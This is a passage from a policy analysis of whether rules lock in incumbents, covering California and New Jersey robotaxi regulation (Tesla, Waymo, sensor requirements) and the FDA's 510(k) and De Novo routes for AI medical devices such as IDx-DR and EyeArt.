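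Tesla (2025) accepted driver training and advance notice to riders but opposed the quarterly reports. It argued that the reports would treat two different technologies alike, give the commission large amounts of data of little value and exceed its powers over autonomous vehicles. It also argued that they might discourage carriers from using a technology that prevents crashes. Tesla (2026) replied that a passenger's consent should not be required to switch on a Level 2 system, because SAE's scheme leaves that decision to the driver.

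The claim about preventing crashes needs better evidence than Tesla offered. Tesla reported one crash per 6.36 million miles with its Autopilot technology in use, against one per 702,000 miles for US cars in general. Drivers tend to use such systems on easier roads, and Teslas are newer than the average car, so the comparison overstates the software's safety benefit. Tesla also cited insurance research linking driver assistance with fewer crashes, but according to Tesla's own footnote, that research covered automatic braking and lane and blind-spot warnings, none of which drives the car.

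Tesla also said the commission's record contained no evidence that Level 2 cars put passengers at extra risk. That may be true, but the commission does not collect the data that would show whether they do.

On names, Tesla argued that existing law already prohibits misleading advertisements and that the DMV can enforce it. The DMV brought a case against Tesla in 2022 over the names "Autopilot" and "Full Self-Driving", but an administrative judge did not rule against the company until December 2025. Existing law can work, but slow enforcement can leave passengers confused for years about who is driving.

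None of this is settled. The commission's September 2026 draft did not rule on Level 2.

### What a power cut revealed

On 20 December 2025 a power failure knocked out traffic lights across nearly a third of San Francisco. Waymo's cars treat a dead signal as a four-way stop, but sometimes they send a request to a remote employee to confirm that it is safe to go. At about 5 p.m. the requests began to come in faster than staff could answer them, and some cars waited at junctions and added to the congestion. Waymo suspended the service an hour later.

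The 829 Waymo cars that operated in the affected area that day stopped a total of 1,593 times. More than 96% of the stops ended with the car driving on by itself, and Waymo knew of two cars that emergency crews had moved by hand. Waymo cautions that many of the stops may have had other causes, such as ordinary traffic.

Tesla reported that the outage affected none of its cars and credited its software's training. But every Tesla had a person in the driver's seat who could drive through a dark junction, so the episode does not show whose software handled the outage better. Outsiders cannot tell how often Tesla's drivers stepped in. The commission had already defined a stoppage event, so it could ask Waymo for its numbers in precise terms. Waymo at first claimed that the numbers were confidential and then released them voluntarily.

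Tesla also used the outage to tell the commission that it keeps its remote operators in the United States. It listed the advantages and encouraged further discussion. A rule requiring domestic operators would cost Tesla nothing but might be expensive for its rivals.

### What Tesla gives up

Under the Level 2 category, Tesla doesn't have to file the reports, but it can't offer driverless service in California. Most of the money in robotaxis is likely to be in driverless service. If a driver costs $30 an hour and a car completes two rides an hour, the driver adds $15 to the cost of each ride. The company also needs more drivers each time it adds cars. Tesla could apply for the permits that Waymo holds, but it would then have to go through the testing stages, prepare a safety case and file the data reports.

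A company that improves driver assistance step by step faces none of these requirements until it tells the driver to stop watching the road, and then it faces all of them at once. This gives it a reason to keep calling the system Level 2 after the software no longer needs supervision. Its earlier miles probably do not count toward the testing minimums, which apply to autonomous vehicles, because California does not classify a supervised Tesla as one.

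The commission also designed California's permit programmes for carriers that own and run their fleets, as Waymo does. At the time of the 2025 order, it had no rules for platforms that dispatch another company's autonomous cars, as Uber plans to do, or for customers who use their own autonomous cars as taxis, which is part of Tesla's plan. Tesla objected to a "regulatory preference for corporate-owned autonomous vehicles" and listed fifteen states with laws on autonomous ride networks. It said most of those states let privately owned cars take part.

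Nevada is one of the fifteen. The Nevada Department of Business & Industry announced in August that Tesla may run up to 5,000 fully autonomous vehicles around Las Vegas in its first 12 months (*Nevada Transportation Authority Approves Autonomous Vehicle Network Applications for Tesla, Waymo*, 2026). Waymo and a third company, Aviari, may each run up to 1,000. Tesla, which California treats as a limousine operator, has the largest driverless allowance of the three in Nevada.

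A company that is allowed to run taxis without a safety rider may still not be ready to do so. If Tesla keeps safety riders in its taxis where the law does not require them, California's permits are probably not the main thing holding it back.

### States that require a driver and states that do not

New York is much stricter than California. Its traffic law requires drivers to keep at least one hand on the wheel while the car is moving, and its testing programme, begun in 2017, requires a licensed person in the driver's seat. Waymo received permission in 2025 to test up to eight cars in New York City with trained staff at the wheel. In January 2026 Governor Kathy Hochul proposed allowing limited driverless services outside the city, but withdrew the plan the next month. Tesla can sell its supervised software to New Yorkers, but Waymo cannot sell them driverless rides.

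In 2025, Boston city councillors proposed an ordinance that would require a human safety operator in every autonomous vehicle and a study of the effects on the city, including on jobs. A company could still run robotaxis, but it would have to pay for the sensors, the software and a person in each car.

Texas has allowed cars with nobody inside since 2017 and does not let cities add their own rules. Senate Bill 2807, passed in 2025, requires companies to have authorisation from the Texas DMV to run driverless vehicles commercially, a requirement in force since 28 May 2026. The company must certify, among other things, that the vehicle can obey traffic law and bring itself to a safe stop if the system fails, and must file a plan for emergency crews. The department can suspend the authorisation if the vehicles endanger the public.

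Texas requires no minimum mileage or supervised stage, so it relies on the company's assurances beforehand and on enforcement afterwards. The rules formally treat newcomers and established firms alike, but the state learns that a system is weak from how it behaves on public roads with passengers inside.

### The case for testing in stages

A safety driver can correct mistakes that the developer did not foresee, and a small fleet limits the damage from any that go uncorrected. The stages also give regulators a record to judge before the driver leaves the car. In testimony to the US Senate, Waymo described its own checks before starting driverless service in a new location. It also cited an analysis, done with the reinsurer Swiss Re, of its first 25 million driverless miles. The analysis found 88% fewer property-damage claims and 92% fewer injury claims than for human-driven cars. Those results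 are good, but they do not show that the state's stages produced them, since Waymo might have tested just as carefully without being required to.

Having a person in the driver's seat does not guarantee safety. In March 2018, one of Uber's test cars killed a pedestrian, Elaine Herzberg, in Tempe, Arizona, while its safety driver was looking at a phone. People find it hard to keep watching a machine that rarely goes wrong, and it gets harder as the software improves. Tesla's system warns an inattentive driver and, if the driver does not respond, switches itself off for the rest of the trip. That helps, but drivers in Tesla's service face the same difficulty as those in Waymo's early tests, which is a good reason to collect data on both.

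Some dangers do not show up in testing. Ten cars could complete 50,000 miles without sending more requests than their remote staff could answer. The failure in San Francisco took both hundreds of cars and a power cut. The DMV's April rules address this better than a mileage count, because they let the agency limit a company's fleet size, area, speed or operation in bad weather when public safety requires it.

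### Unions and Uber

The Teamsters, a union that represents many truck and delivery drivers, want a permanent requirement that a person be in the vehicle. When the commission let Waymo and Cruise expand in San Francisco in August 2023, the Teamsters (2023) called the decision irresponsible and cited nearly 70 safety incidents that the city had reported over the previous year. That count means little without the number of miles driven or a comparison with human drivers. But the union's warning seemed more justified two months later, after Cruise's accident.

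The Teamsters also backed AB 316, a bill requiring a trained human in heavy autonomous vehicles. The legislature passed it, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it. The April 2026 rules then lifted California's ban on autonomous trucks, and the union sued in August to have the rules repealed. Days later the state gave Aurora and Kodiak its first permits to test such trucks, according to *California's first self-driving trucks are already testing* (Popa, 2026).

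The union has an interest in protecting drivers' jobs, as the building unions did in Stigler's account. Its safety claims may still be true, but a legislature should ask what evidence would persuade the union to accept vehicles without drivers. If no evidence would, requiring a driver is a jobs policy. A government may well want to protect drivers' livelihoods, but it could do so openly, with a levy on driverless rides or money for retraining.

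In a white paper on the transition to autonomous vehicles, Uber (2026) argued for a "hybrid network" in which robotaxis and human drivers serve the same riders. It said robotaxis still have to cope with severe weather, emergencies and natural disasters, and that a hybrid network would let them grow gradually instead of flooding congested streets. The first argument is reasonable, since a city that depended wholly on robotaxis would have had trouble moving people on the evening of 20 December. But if a city made the hybrid network a licence condition, Uber would already have the human drivers, while Waymo and Tesla would have to recruit their own or put their cars on a platform like Uber's.

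### Which of these rules lock anyone in

California's testing stages burden a company that removes the driver more than one that keeps the driver. Risk explains that difference well, because without a driver nobody is left to correct the software. Any manufacturer can complete the stages, and the mileage takes weeks or months. Waymo is ahead mostly because it started earlier and has better software. The two-agency process for each expansion is harder to defend, though it mainly slows Waymo, which is already ahead.

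The exemption of Level 2 systems from reporting is more doubtful. Responsibility does differ, since Tesla's driver answers for the car's behaviour, and it would be absurd to demand quarterly reports from every Lyft driver with lane keeping. But this does not justify exempting a company that uses its own software on nearly every paid trip with a trained employee watching. The commission already requires reports from an autonomous taxi with a safety driver, and the risk to a passenger in a Tesla is not obviously lower. The state could ask any carrier that relies on driving software across a fleet to report miles, crashes and the number of times a driver took over, whatever level the maker assigns. The advantage to Tesla is modest so far, but it will grow if the commission keeps postponing the question while the service expands.

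New York's rules come closest to lock-in. They favour driver assistance over driverless cars, and they favour the taxi and ride-hailing businesses that already employ drivers. Risk justified the rules when no car could drive itself safely, and may still justify them for an unproven system. But a company cannot become exempt by showing that its system is safe, however many safe miles it records in other states. The Boston proposal would have the same defect if the council adopted it without an end point. A city that wants a person in the car during the early years could require one until the company meets stated conditions, much like the first stage of California's process.

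## A bill that specifies the sensors: New Jersey S1677

New York's law gives companies no way to qualify to remove the driver. A New Jersey bill, S1677, would let them qualify, but only with cars that have cameras and two other kinds of sensor. Tesla's cars rely on cameras alone.

The bill would set up a three-year pilot programme for Level 4 and 5 vehicles under the state's Department of Transportation. Nobody could test or operate such a vehicle in the state outside the programme. On 11 May 2026 the Senate Transportation Committee adopted a revised text, the New Jersey Legislature's *Senate Committee Substitute for Senate, No. 1677* (2026).

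### Who could comply with each clause

Section 2(d) requires a trained, licensed and sober person in the driver's seat who watches the road and can take manual control immediately. Waymo's Jaguars and any Tesla with a steering wheel could meet this requirement now. Zoox's robotaxi and Tesla's Cybercab could not, because they have no manual controls.

Section 2(e) waives the driver requirement once the manufacturer meets two criteria. First, it must have tested the vehicle for at least 50,000 miles in the conditions where it will operate and submitted an assessment that supports its safety claims. Second, it must have completed 50,000 miles on New Jersey's public roads with a person in the driver's seat, without causing a major incident. The text has no rule on whether the same miles can count towards both totals.

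Waymo would have to drive the New Jersey miles, but it would not have to change its cars. The supervised stage would be harder for Zoox's vehicle and the Cybercab, which have no driver's seat. Their developers might drive the miles in ordinary cars with the same software and sensors, but the clause refers to "the fully autonomous vehicle", so the department might not accept a substitute.

Section 4(b) requires an emergency stop that a driver or emergency crew can use. It also requires that human drivers be able to take control at any time, by methods "including, but not limited to" the brake, accelerator or steering wheel. That wording might allow a plug-in controller, and a car that has earned the waiver has no human driver to take over. Electrek's *New bill would ban Tesla's camera-only Robotaxi, not Waymo* reads the bill more strictly, as excluding the Cybercab because the bill favours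 conventional controls. The supervised miles are a bigger obstacle for vehicles without those controls.

Section 4(e) requires "a camera system and two distinct sensing modalities". If the cameras fail, the other sensors must detect and track obstacles so the car can avoid them while coming to a safe stop. The bill does not define a modality, but in practice the two would be lidar, which measures distance with laser pulses, and radar, which uses radio waves. Waymo and Zoox cars carry both. Every Tesla would need new hardware and software that can use it. The clause would also exclude a car with cameras and lidar but no radar, and a car that drove well on lidar and radar without cameras.

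The sensor requirement applies even with a test driver in the car, so Tesla could not use supervised testing to show that cameras are enough. It could still run a Level 2 service with a driver, but, as in California, those miles probably would not count.

Tesla would also have no way to seek an exception, because the bill lets the state's transportation commissioner add requirements under section 4(n) but not waive the sensor requirement. Zoox, by contrast, could offer evidence of equal safety through a federal procedure.

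Other clauses burden some companies more than others, depending on their size or business. Each vehicle needs $5 million in liability insurance, self-insurance or a bond, which Alphabet, Amazon and Tesla can provide more easily than a start-up. At the Senate hearing, a business association asked lawmakers to lower the amount or apply it to a whole fleet, according to New Jersey Monitor's *Driverless cars get green light from NJ Senate panel*. Section 6 bars the vehicles from school zones, construction zones and areas where cars often hit pedestrians, which would make any robotaxi service less useful.

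### How the sensors got into the bill

The bill's sponsor, Senator Andrew Zwicker, introduced an earlier version, the New Jersey Legislature's *Senate, No. 4702* (2025), in October 2025. It required pedestrian detection, automatic emergency braking and lane keeping but did not specify any sensors. It also required a driver in the car for the whole pilot, which Waymo warned could delay its service until 2028, according to the radio station New Jersey 101.5. The May 2026 text added the sensor clause and let companies qualify to operate without a driver. Waymo testified in favour of that text.

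Both changes helped Waymo against Tesla, but that does not prove that Waymo asked for the second. The public demand for sensor rules came from a campaign group, Safe Autonomous Vehicles Everywhere in the United States (SAVE-US). Its launch programme, which CBT News published, criticised camera-only cars and called for sensor redundancy. The group's campaign director, Shua Sanchez, later told an Assembly committee that a mix of cameras, radar and lidar prevents crashes best.

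Zwicker, a physicist at the Princeton Plasma Physics Laboratory, became enthusiastic about self-driving cars after riding in a Waymo in Phoenix. But he doubts that software using a single type of sensor can yet handle everything a person can. "This is not anti-Tesla," he told The Verge, as quoted in The Next Web's *New Jersey could ban Tesla's Robotaxi with one line about sensors*. There is no reason to doubt him, but a legislator who learns what a good robotaxi is by riding in a Waymo may well write a rule that matches Waymo's design.

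In June, Tesla asked its customers to lobby against the bill, and Electrek reports that about 4,000 emails reached Zwicker's office in a single day. Tesla's *Contact Members of the New Jersey Legislature to Oppose S. 1677* calls the bill "anti-competitive favoritism" and asks for a technology-neutral law based on outcomes. That is a fair criticism of the sensor clause. Tesla also claims that the bill has no pathway to commercial service, but section 2(g) allows paid rides without a driver once a company has its authorisation.

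Many owners feared that the state would disable driver assistance in their cars. Zwicker answered that the bill concerns driverless commercial fleets. One section does affect driver assistance, but it only requires sellers to explain the system's limits in writing and forbids marketing that suggests the car can drive itself.

### The evidence on cameras alone

Cameras record colour and fine detail, so they work well for reading lane markings and traffic lights. They work badly in glare, heavy rain, fog and darkness, and mud or snow can cover the lens. A second camera helps little because the same fog affects both. Suppose each of two sensors misses a pedestrian once in 1,000 encounters. If the misses were independent, both sensors would miss the same pedestrian about once in a million encounters. If fog caused every miss by blinding both sensors at once, the figure would stay at one in 1,000.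 The risk of shared failures is the best argument for adding a different kind of sensor, and it matters more when nobody is at the wheel.

Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, argues that extra sensors send conflicting signals and make the car less safe, and that people drive with vision alone. The conflict is a real engineering problem, since the software has to decide which sensor to rely on. But removing the radar also removes a way to detect camera errors.

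The road evidence for requiring lidar is suggestive but not conclusive. Philip Koopman, who studies self-driving safety at Carnegie Mellon University, said that a car needs lidar to run "24/7 across the majority of public roads in New Jersey today". He also warned that flaws hidden in a fleet of 100 cars can appear when it grows to 10,000. The Next Web counted 42 driverless Teslas in Texas in July, against 577 authorised Waymos. Electrek put Waymo's national fleet above 3,500. It also described a demonstration in which a camera-only car drove into a fake wall that a car with lidar detected, though the wall was a stunt and such obstacles are rare on real roads.

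Waymo's record is good evidence that its whole system works, but weaker evidence about lidar, because Waymo also has more driverless experience and different software. A fair comparison would test the same car on the same roads with its extra sensors on and off, and neither side has cited such a test.

Extra sensors do not guarantee that a car will avoid a crash. The Uber test car that killed Elaine Herzberg had lidar and radar, which detected her more than five seconds before the impact, but the software failed to work out what she was and where she was going. In the Intel paper *Sensors, Safety Models and A System-Level Approach*, Weast (2020) argues that engineers can judge a sensor only within the design of the whole vehicle.

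Koopman's claim is also narrower than section 4(e) because it concerns only cars that run at all hours on most roads. A company could limit its service to dry daylight on a few streets, and section 2(k) requires the commissioner to stop the cars in extreme weather. The sensor clause has no exception for such limits.

Cost is Tesla's main commercial reason for using cameras alone. An opinion piece in the New Jersey Globe put Waymo's extra sensors at about $100,000 a car. DeMattia points out in *New Jersey Law Would Outlaw Tesla's Camera-Based Robotaxi Tech* that Rivian and Lucid plan to fit lidar to cars for ordinary buyers, so that cannot be the price of lidar in general. Even at a much lower price, lidar would add to the cost of a car that Tesla wants to build cheaply in large numbers.

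### Rewriting 4(e) as a test

Section 4(a) of the bill already requires a controlled stop after a system failure, so the legislature could turn 4(e) into a test of that ability. The new 4(e) might read: "With all cameras disabled, in any conditions in which the company proposes to operate, the vehicle shall come to a safe stop without hitting an obstacle, including one that appears after the cameras fail."

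The last phrase is essential. A car braking from 20 metres a second (about 45 miles an hour) at 4 metres per second squared takes 5 seconds and 50 metres to stop. It could use memory to avoid everything in its last camera image, but it would not see a child who ran out during those 5 seconds.

This version would allow a car with cameras and lidar but no radar, or one with a sensor that nobody sells yet. It would still exclude Tesla, because a camera-only car cannot see the road with its cameras off. For Tesla to have a chance of passing, the state would have to test the causes of failure instead, such as low sun, an unlit road, heavy rain, mud on the lenses or the loss of one computer. If Koopman is right, Tesla would fail some of those tests today, but the state would then have a safety reason for keeping Tesla's cars off the road in those conditions.

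The state would have to measure several things:

- whether the car hits anything, and how close it comes, with targets that include child-sized dummies and dark clothing
- where it stops, since a car that halts in a fast lane may cause a crash behind it
- how often it brakes or swerves for nothing, because a car that stops at every shadow would pass the other tests
- how the results change with speed, light and weather.

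It would also have to decide how many runs are enough. If a car passes *n* independent runs without a failure, the state can be 95% confident that its failure rate is below *p*, where (1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05, or roughly *n* = 3/*p*. At that confidence level, showing a failure rate below 1% would take about 300 runs without a failure, and showing a rate below one in 10,000 would take about 30,000. The state could not do that many on a test track for every company and every major software update, so it would have to rely partly on simulation and check the simulator against real runs. Section 8 already requires the department to set up closed test sites, and application fees could pay for some of the work.

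### Progress in New Jersey and New York

After the May vote, S1677 went to the Senate's budget committee. The Assembly version, A3968, passed its first committee on 1 June by four votes to none, with two abstentions, according to Trenton Journal's *New Jersey moves closer to driverless car testing*. It then went to the Assembly's appropriations committee. In July, The Verge still expected a vote later in the year (*The robotaxi law that could ban Tesla*).

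New York legislators put a similar requirement in the definition of a fully autonomous vehicle. The New York State Senate's statewide bill, *S. 344--A* (2025), defined such a vehicle by its SAE level. The amended version, *S. 344--B* (2025), dropped the level and required two sensing modalities in addition to cameras. A driverless camera-only car would therefore not count as a fully autonomous vehicle, however well it drove, and would remain under the existing law that requires a hand on the wheel.

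Unlike S1677, the New York bill would exempt vehicles without manual controls from equipment rules that matter only to a human driver, so it would suit Zoox better. A narrower bill, the New York State Senate's *S. 10473* (2026), has the same sensor clause but covers only Albany and Rensselaer counties and would expire in July 2028. It went to the Senate's transportation committee in May.

### Whether the sensor clause is lock-in

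Under S1677, Waymo could join the pilot with its current cars, while Tesla would have to add two kinds of sensor or stay out.

Risk explains part of that. A driverless car needs a backup when its cameras fail, and the evidence that cameras alone are enough is weak. But risk does not explain why the bill requires two more kinds of sensor when one good one might do, or why the rule applies while a trained driver is in the car as the backup. If the legislature suspended 4(e) during the supervised stage and required Tesla to report each time the driver took over, the state would learn something about camera-only driving at little extra risk.

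The clause would expire with the rest of the act when the department submits its final report, due within six months of the end of the three-year pilot. A federal standard could displace it sooner, because federal law bars states from keeping a different rule on any aspect of vehicle performance that a federal standard covers. The Trump administration is working towards performance standards for self-driving cars, according to Axios' *Robotaxi growth meets a regulatory maze* (2026).

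But every car in the pilot would have at least three kinds of sensor, so the department would write its recommendations without any evidence from New Jersey about cars with fewer. If the pilot had a good safety record, the department could easily recommend keeping the sensor clause in a permanent law, even though the pilot had not tested whether the clause was needed. New York's statewide bill has no expiry date, so its sensor requirement would stand until the legislature amended it.

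## Clearing a medical device by comparing it with an earlier one

New Jersey's S1677 would require robotaxi companies to fit particular sensors, whereas US law on medical devices seldom prescribes parts. For most devices that need review before sale, the maker has to show that the product is "substantially equivalent" to a device already on the US market, which the law calls a predicate. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) runs this procedure, known as 510(k) clearance after the section of the law that created it. *Substantial Equivalence Premarket Review* (Shapiro, 2014), a lawyer's defence of the procedure, puts its share of reviewed devices at about 98%.

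### The questions in a 510(k) review

In 1976 Congress told the FDA to sort devices into three classes according to how much regulation they need. Bandages are in Class I, glucose meters in Class II and artificial heart valves in Class III. A new device starts in Class III, however harmless, unless its maker can link it to a device in a lower class. *The 510(k) Program* (2014), the FDA's guide for applicants and staff, sets out the questions reviewers ask.

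1. Is there a suitable predicate? The maker proposes one, which must be legally on the market and must not itself need premarket approval, the procedure for high-risk devices.
2. Does the new device have the same intended use? A different group of patients or a different disease need not count as a new use, unless the change affects safety or effectiveness in a way that a comparison cannot settle.
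3. Does it have the same technological characteristics, such as materials, design and energy source? If so, the FDA can clear it.
4. If the technology differs, do the differences raise different questions of safety and effectiveness? If they do, the device is not equivalent.
5. If they do not, do the maker's data show that the device is as safe and effective as the predicate? Reviewers check the test methods first and then the results.

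An electronic thermometer, for example, works differently from a glass one, but both raise the question of whether the reading is accurate, which a laboratory test can answer. A thermometer implanted under the skin would raise new questions about infection.

A maker that fails only because its data are inadequate can apply again with better data. A device that has no predicate, has a new use or raises new safety questions stays in Class III, and its maker has to take another route.

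The comparison saves the maker a great deal of work, because the FDA relies partly on what it has already decided about the predicate. Fewer than a tenth of 510(k) devices rely on clinical evidence, meaning studies in patients. The FDA's *CDRH's New Draft Guidances to Continue to Modernize the 510(k) Program* (2023) lists four situations in which the agency may ask for such evidence: the new device differs from the predicate in its stated medical uses, it differs in its technology, laboratory tests cannot settle the comparison, or doctors have discovered a new risk in the predicate.

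### How a stopgap became the main route

Congress did not expect 510(k) to last. Shapiro explains that the FDA needed time to classify every device on sale in 1976, and that those older devices would meanwhile have had an advantage over new competitors. Congress therefore let equivalent new devices enter the market on the same terms. The rule now favours products that resemble older ones, although Congress created it partly to protect new competitors from incumbents.

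The FDA took 14 years to classify the existing devices. Congress had wanted performance standards to be the main control on Class II devices, but the agency issued very few. Kessler and Phillips (2010), in *Public Health Effectiveness of the FDA 510(k) Clearance Process*, add that the FDA lacked the resources to move many devices to premarket approval. It did have the resources to compare new devices with earlier ones.

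Until 1990 a maker had to trace its chain of predicates back to a device sold before the 1976 law. Congress then let any cleared device serve as a predicate, so the pool now grows with each clearance. Kessler and Phillips give the example of surgical mesh, which began as metal and plastic screens for reinforcing weak tissue. The FDA cleared 547 mesh products over 34 years, and by 2010 some used absorbable biological materials. The vehicle standard that requires a brake pedal had no comparable way to adapt, and NHTSA has had to propose amending it.

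### When there is no predicate

The maker of a new kind of device with low or moderate risk can ask for De Novo classification. The FDA decides whether the device belongs in Class I or II and may write special controls, which are requirements for that type of device, such as particular tests or labels. The device can then serve as a predicate for others.

Congress created the De Novo pathway in 1997 because new kinds of low-risk device had faced the same review as heart valves. At first, a maker had to file a 510(k) and have it refused before it could apply for De Novo review. Congress dropped that step in 2012. The FDA authorised 65 De Novo devices from 1997 to 2012 and 165 from 2013 to 2018.

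Premarket approval is for devices that sustain life, matter greatly to health or could cause serious harm, when controls on the device type are not enough. The maker must prove that its device is safe and effective, and cannot rely on the device's similarity to another.

The table shows the fees and review times for each route. The fees, from FDA's *Medical Device User Fee Amendments (MDUFA)*, apply until 30 September 2027. The target times, from FDA's *Performance Report to Congress*, count only the days when the agency has the application. The average times, from FDA's *Agenda for Quarterly Meeting on MDUFA V (FY 2023-2027) Performance* (2026), also include the days the FDA spent waiting for the maker to answer questions. These averages cover applications from fiscal years 2023 to 2025 at the office that reviews eye, dental, breathing and some other devices.

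| | 510(k) | De Novo | Premarket approval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk of the device | Low to moderate | Low to moderate | High |
| Predicate | Required | None exists | Not used |
| Standard fee | $28,653 | $191,020 | $636,732 |
| Small-business fee | $7,163 | $47,755 | $159,183 |
| Target for the FDA's own review | 90 days | 150 days | 180 days, or 320 with an advisory committee |
| Average total time, by year of application | 160 to 168 days | 250 to 284 days | 259 to 356 days |

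In that office, a De Novo request took about three months longer than a 510(k). The office granted 13 of the 30 De Novo requests, whereas it cleared about 80% of the 510(k)s it had finished with by the end of June 2026. The failures include applications that makers withdrew or stopped answering questions about. Thirty requests is a small sample, and some of those devices may not have worked. Still, a firm choosing between a familiar design and a new one would have to consider those odds.

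The fees and review times don't include the clinical study, which is usually the largest expense. How much a later entrant saves therefore depends on whether the FDA asks it for a study too.

### IDx-DR and EyeArt

Diabetic retinopathy is damage to the blood vessels of the retina caused by diabetes, and it can eventually lead to blindness. Doctors can often prevent blindness if they find the damage early, but many patients do not get regular eye examinations. IDx-DR is an AI system that reads retinal photographs taken in an ordinary clinic and reports whether the patient has more than mild retinopathy, without a doctor having to interpret the images. No device on the US market did this, so the company, IDx, had no predicate.

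*Pivotal Trial of an Autonomous AI-Based Diagnostic System* (Abràmoff et al., 2018) describes IDx's test of the system on 900 people with diabetes at ten primary care sites. Specialists at a reading centre in Wisconsin independently judged each case using more detailed images. Of the 819 patients whose results the researchers could analyse, 198 had more than mild disease, and IDx-DR found 173 of them (87.4%). It correctly cleared 556 of the other 621 (89.5%). IDx had committed in advance to exceeding 85% on the first measure and 82.5% on the second.

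The FDA granted the De Novo request in April 2018, about three months after IDx applied. That is far quicker than the averages in the table, partly because the agency had given the system priority as a "breakthrough" device. It put this kind of software in Class II and wrote special controls for it. A maker must:

- document the algorithm, the cameras it needs and what happens when a component fails
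- supply clinical data on how often the software is right and wrong in the conditions where clinics will use it
- train the people who take the photographs and test whether the training works
- write a protocol that identifies which later changes to the device could affect its safety.

EyeArt, made by Eyenuk, does the same job. The FDA cleared it in August 2020 through a 510(k) that used IDx-DR as the predicate. Eyenuk had enrolled 942 people at 15 primary care and eye clinics, and Ipp and colleagues (2021) published results for 893 of them. EyeArt detected 95.5% of the eyes with more than mild disease and correctly ruled it out in 85.0% of the others.

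EyeArt caught more disease than IDx's system and raised more false alarms. The two sets of figures don't show which system is better, because IDx counted patients and Eyenuk counted eyes, and the clinics differed. A developer can also trade missed cases for false alarms, or the reverse, by changing the score at which its software reports disease.

| | IDx-DR | EyeArt |
|---|---|---|
| Route | De Novo, April 2018 | 510(k), August 2020 |
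| People enrolled | 900 | 942 |
| Disease found | 87.4% of patients who had it | 95.5% of eyes that had it |
| Correctly cleared | 89.5% of patients without it | 85.0% of eyes without it |
| Had to show | That controls could make this type of software reasonably safe and effective | Equivalence to IDx-DR and compliance with the special controls |

Eyenuk still had to pay for a trial, which began in April 2017, a year before the FDA authorised IDx-DR, and ended in May 2018. But it did not have to persuade the FDA that software could make this diagnosis without a doctor, and it knew from the special controls what evidence the agency expected. At today's fees it would also have saved $162,367. In return for going first, IDx had the US market to itself for more than two years. That seems a fair trade-off, in large part because the special controls require every later entrant to produce its own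 clinical data.

The controls also do not prescribe a type of neural network or a set of training images, so a rival with a very different algorithm can use the same route. But the device type covers only software that analyses images of the eye. If a company developed a blood test that detected diabetic retinopathy as reliably as IDx-DR, and perhaps more cheaply, the company could not use IDx-DR as a predicate and would probably need its own De Novo request.

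### What it costs to go first

Stern (2017), in *Innovation under Regulatory Uncertainty*, used FDA records to compare review times for high-risk devices that went through premarket approval. The first device in a category spent 7.2 months (34%) longer in review than later ones, which implies about 28 months for the first device and 21 for the others. Stern estimated that a delay of this length adds at least 7% to the total cost of bringing a new high-risk device to market.

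Later entrants in Stern's study could not rely on predicates, which premarket approval does not allow. They were still approved faster than pioneers, apparently because the FDA had learned from the first application what evidence to ask for. Approval times depended little on how new the technology was, but they fell when the agency published guidelines for a type of device. Much of the pioneer's delay therefore came from the agency's uncertainty, which it can reduce without lowering its standards.

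Where predicates are allowed, followers can get devices cleared with less evidence as well as in less time. From 2011 to 2019, the FDA authorised 65 moderate-risk devices for treating patients by De Novo, and decision summaries exist for 63 of them. For 51 of those 63, the makers had run pivotal studies, the main clinical trials meant to support authorisation. These were fairly small, with a median of about 113 patients. By March 2020, competitors had used 16 of the devices as the basis for a 510(k). The first rival typically arrived 364 days after the original, and rivals usually needed no clinical study.

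Suppose a new type of device will earn $18 million in total, including $3 million in the first year, and the pioneer must spend $10 million on a study. If a rival enters at once and they split the market equally, the pioneer earns $9 million, which is $1 million less than the study cost. If the rival needs a year to enter, the pioneer earns the first $3 million alone and half of the remaining $15 million, for a total of $10.5 million, which is $500,000 more than the study cost. A head start can therefore pay for the study, but in this example a delay of much less than a year would be too short.

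Small firms bear much of this burden. According to FDA's *Medical Device User Fee Amendments FY2028-2032 (MDUFA VI)*, they were 81% of De Novo applicants in fiscal year 2025, compared with 51% of 510(k) applicants. Stern found that small firms were less likely than large ones to pioneer high-risk devices, for which going first costs most. Both findings can be true, because a small firm may be able to afford a trial of 113 patients but not the full premarket approval process.

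The FDA's draft agreement for 2028 to 2032 would lower the application fees and add a meeting within the first 30 days of a De Novo review, where the applicant could explain its request to reviewers. That might reduce the kind of uncertainty that Stern measured.

### AI devices with predicates that have no AI

The consultancy Emergo by UL reports that the FDA has authorised more than 1,300 AI-enabled devices. *FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning-Based Medical Devices and Their 510(k) Predicate Networks* (Muehlematter, Bluethgen and Vokinger, 2023), published in The Lancet Digital Health, traces the AI devices that the agency cleared from 2019 to 2021 back to their predicates, then to the predicates' own predicates, and so on. More than a third of the devices had an immediate predicate without any AI. In radiology, the task that the AI performed often changed along the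 chain.

So a company can bring AI to market fairly easily if it can describe the product as an improved version of older software. A program that highlights a suspicious area on a scan for a radiologist resembles earlier programs that processed scans for radiologists. IDx-DR worked without a doctor, and its developer had to file a De Novo request. Clearing devices by comparison with earlier ones therefore favors AI that assists a doctor over AI that works alone. California's permit rules similarly require less of a company that keeps a driver in the seat.

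A difference in risk justifies part of that advantage, since a radiologist can overrule a bad suggestion. But Muehlematter and colleagues worry about the changes of task, because a safety record in one task is weak evidence of safety in another. They found only a few recalls that might have involved the AI itself, which is mildly reassuring. However, somebody has to notice a fault before there can be a recall, and a missed tumour on a scan may not come to light for years.

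### Does resemblance show that a device is safe?

The most prominent criticism of 510(k) came from the Institute of Medicine, which the FDA had asked to review the process. The institute's 2011 report, *Medical Devices and the Public's Health*, concluded that a finding of substantial equivalence cannot ensure that a device is safe and effective, and recommended replacing the process. The central objection is that similarity to a predicate is useful evidence only if the predicate is known to be safe, and the FDA never reviewed many of the original devices for safety.

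A series of comparisons can also hide a gradual decline. Suppose reviewers accepted any new screening program whose detection rate was no more than 3 percentage points below its predicate's. If the first program found 90% of cases, the fourth program after it could find only 78%, even though each had passed its comparison. The special controls for IDx-DR would help expose such a decline because each maker has to report its program's accuracy, but they set no minimum.

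Even a De Novo device may be a weak starting point. Of the 63 treatment devices, 12 had no pivotal study, and another 15 had a pivotal study that missed at least one of its main effectiveness goals. The FDA sometimes accepted these devices because they did well on another measure or were less risky than the alternatives. It ordered a study after sale for only one device, a powered exoskeleton, which the maker later recalled after patients suffered leg fractures.

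Surgical mesh is the best-known case of harm. In 2016, after many women reported serious injuries, the FDA moved mesh for repairing pelvic organ prolapse through the vagina into Class III. In 2019 it ordered the remaining makers to stop selling mesh for this use. Long experience with mesh elsewhere in the body had not shown that this use was safe.

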